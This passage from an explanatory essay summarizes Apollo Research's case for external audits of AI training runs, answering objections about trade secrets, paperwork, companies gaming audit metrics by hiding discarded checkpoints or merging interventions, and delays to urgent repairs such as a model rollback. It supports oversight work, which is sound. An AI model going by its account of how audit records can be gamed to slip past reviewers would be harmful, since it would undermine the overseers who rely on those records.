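Companies most readily object that audits would expose trade secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from secrets that fit in a sentence. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much leaves them. But an auditor who reads a short secret can remember it, so the company has to rely on a confidentiality agreement. Companies in other industries accept this risk when they open their accounts to auditors or their code to security firms.

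β and a stopping step are short secrets, but not very valuable ones. A decision log would reveal more, since it might describe which repairs worked. Apollo still thinks that sharing a log, with redactions if necessary, would be considerably easier for companies to accept than sharing training data. For data, it suggests starting with an outdated run, or with the small amount of training between two neighboring checkpoints that behave very differently.

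The worry about paperwork is harder to answer. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this repeated repair is acceptable, so an auditor could receive a complete log of 40 interventions and not know whether 40 is too many. At first, the records would be more useful for research than for enforcement. Researchers could compare runs that went wrong with runs that didn't, which they can't do while each company keeps its history private. A 26-part form for every minor update would probably produce copied text, so a short record for each released model seems a better place to start.

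Companies could also game whatever the auditors measure, which is an example of Goodhart's law. If auditors object to large numbers of candidates, a team can discard 15 checkpoints informally and record a comparison of only 5. If they count interventions, the team can combine several into one entry. An auditor can make this harder by choosing checkpoints at random from everything the company saved and testing them with prompts the company hasn't seen. The auditor should also avoid turning the record into a score, because companies could then optimize for it.

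The last objection is that review could delay urgent repairs. If OpenAI had needed an auditor's approval to roll back HH, people would have used a worse model for longer. Staff should therefore be free to stop a run, tighten a penalty or restore an older version immediately, and write the record within a day or two. They should need advance approval only to exceed a limit they had set themselves, as the post-training lead did in the invented run.

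Most auditing doesn't have to delay a release. Tests of a final checkpoint can hold up a launch because they can't begin until the model is nearly finished. Apollo points out that outsiders can examine earlier checkpoints and decisions while training continues. They could also study past runs without a launch deadline, and Apollo thinks most of the early value would come from learning how to do such assessments well.
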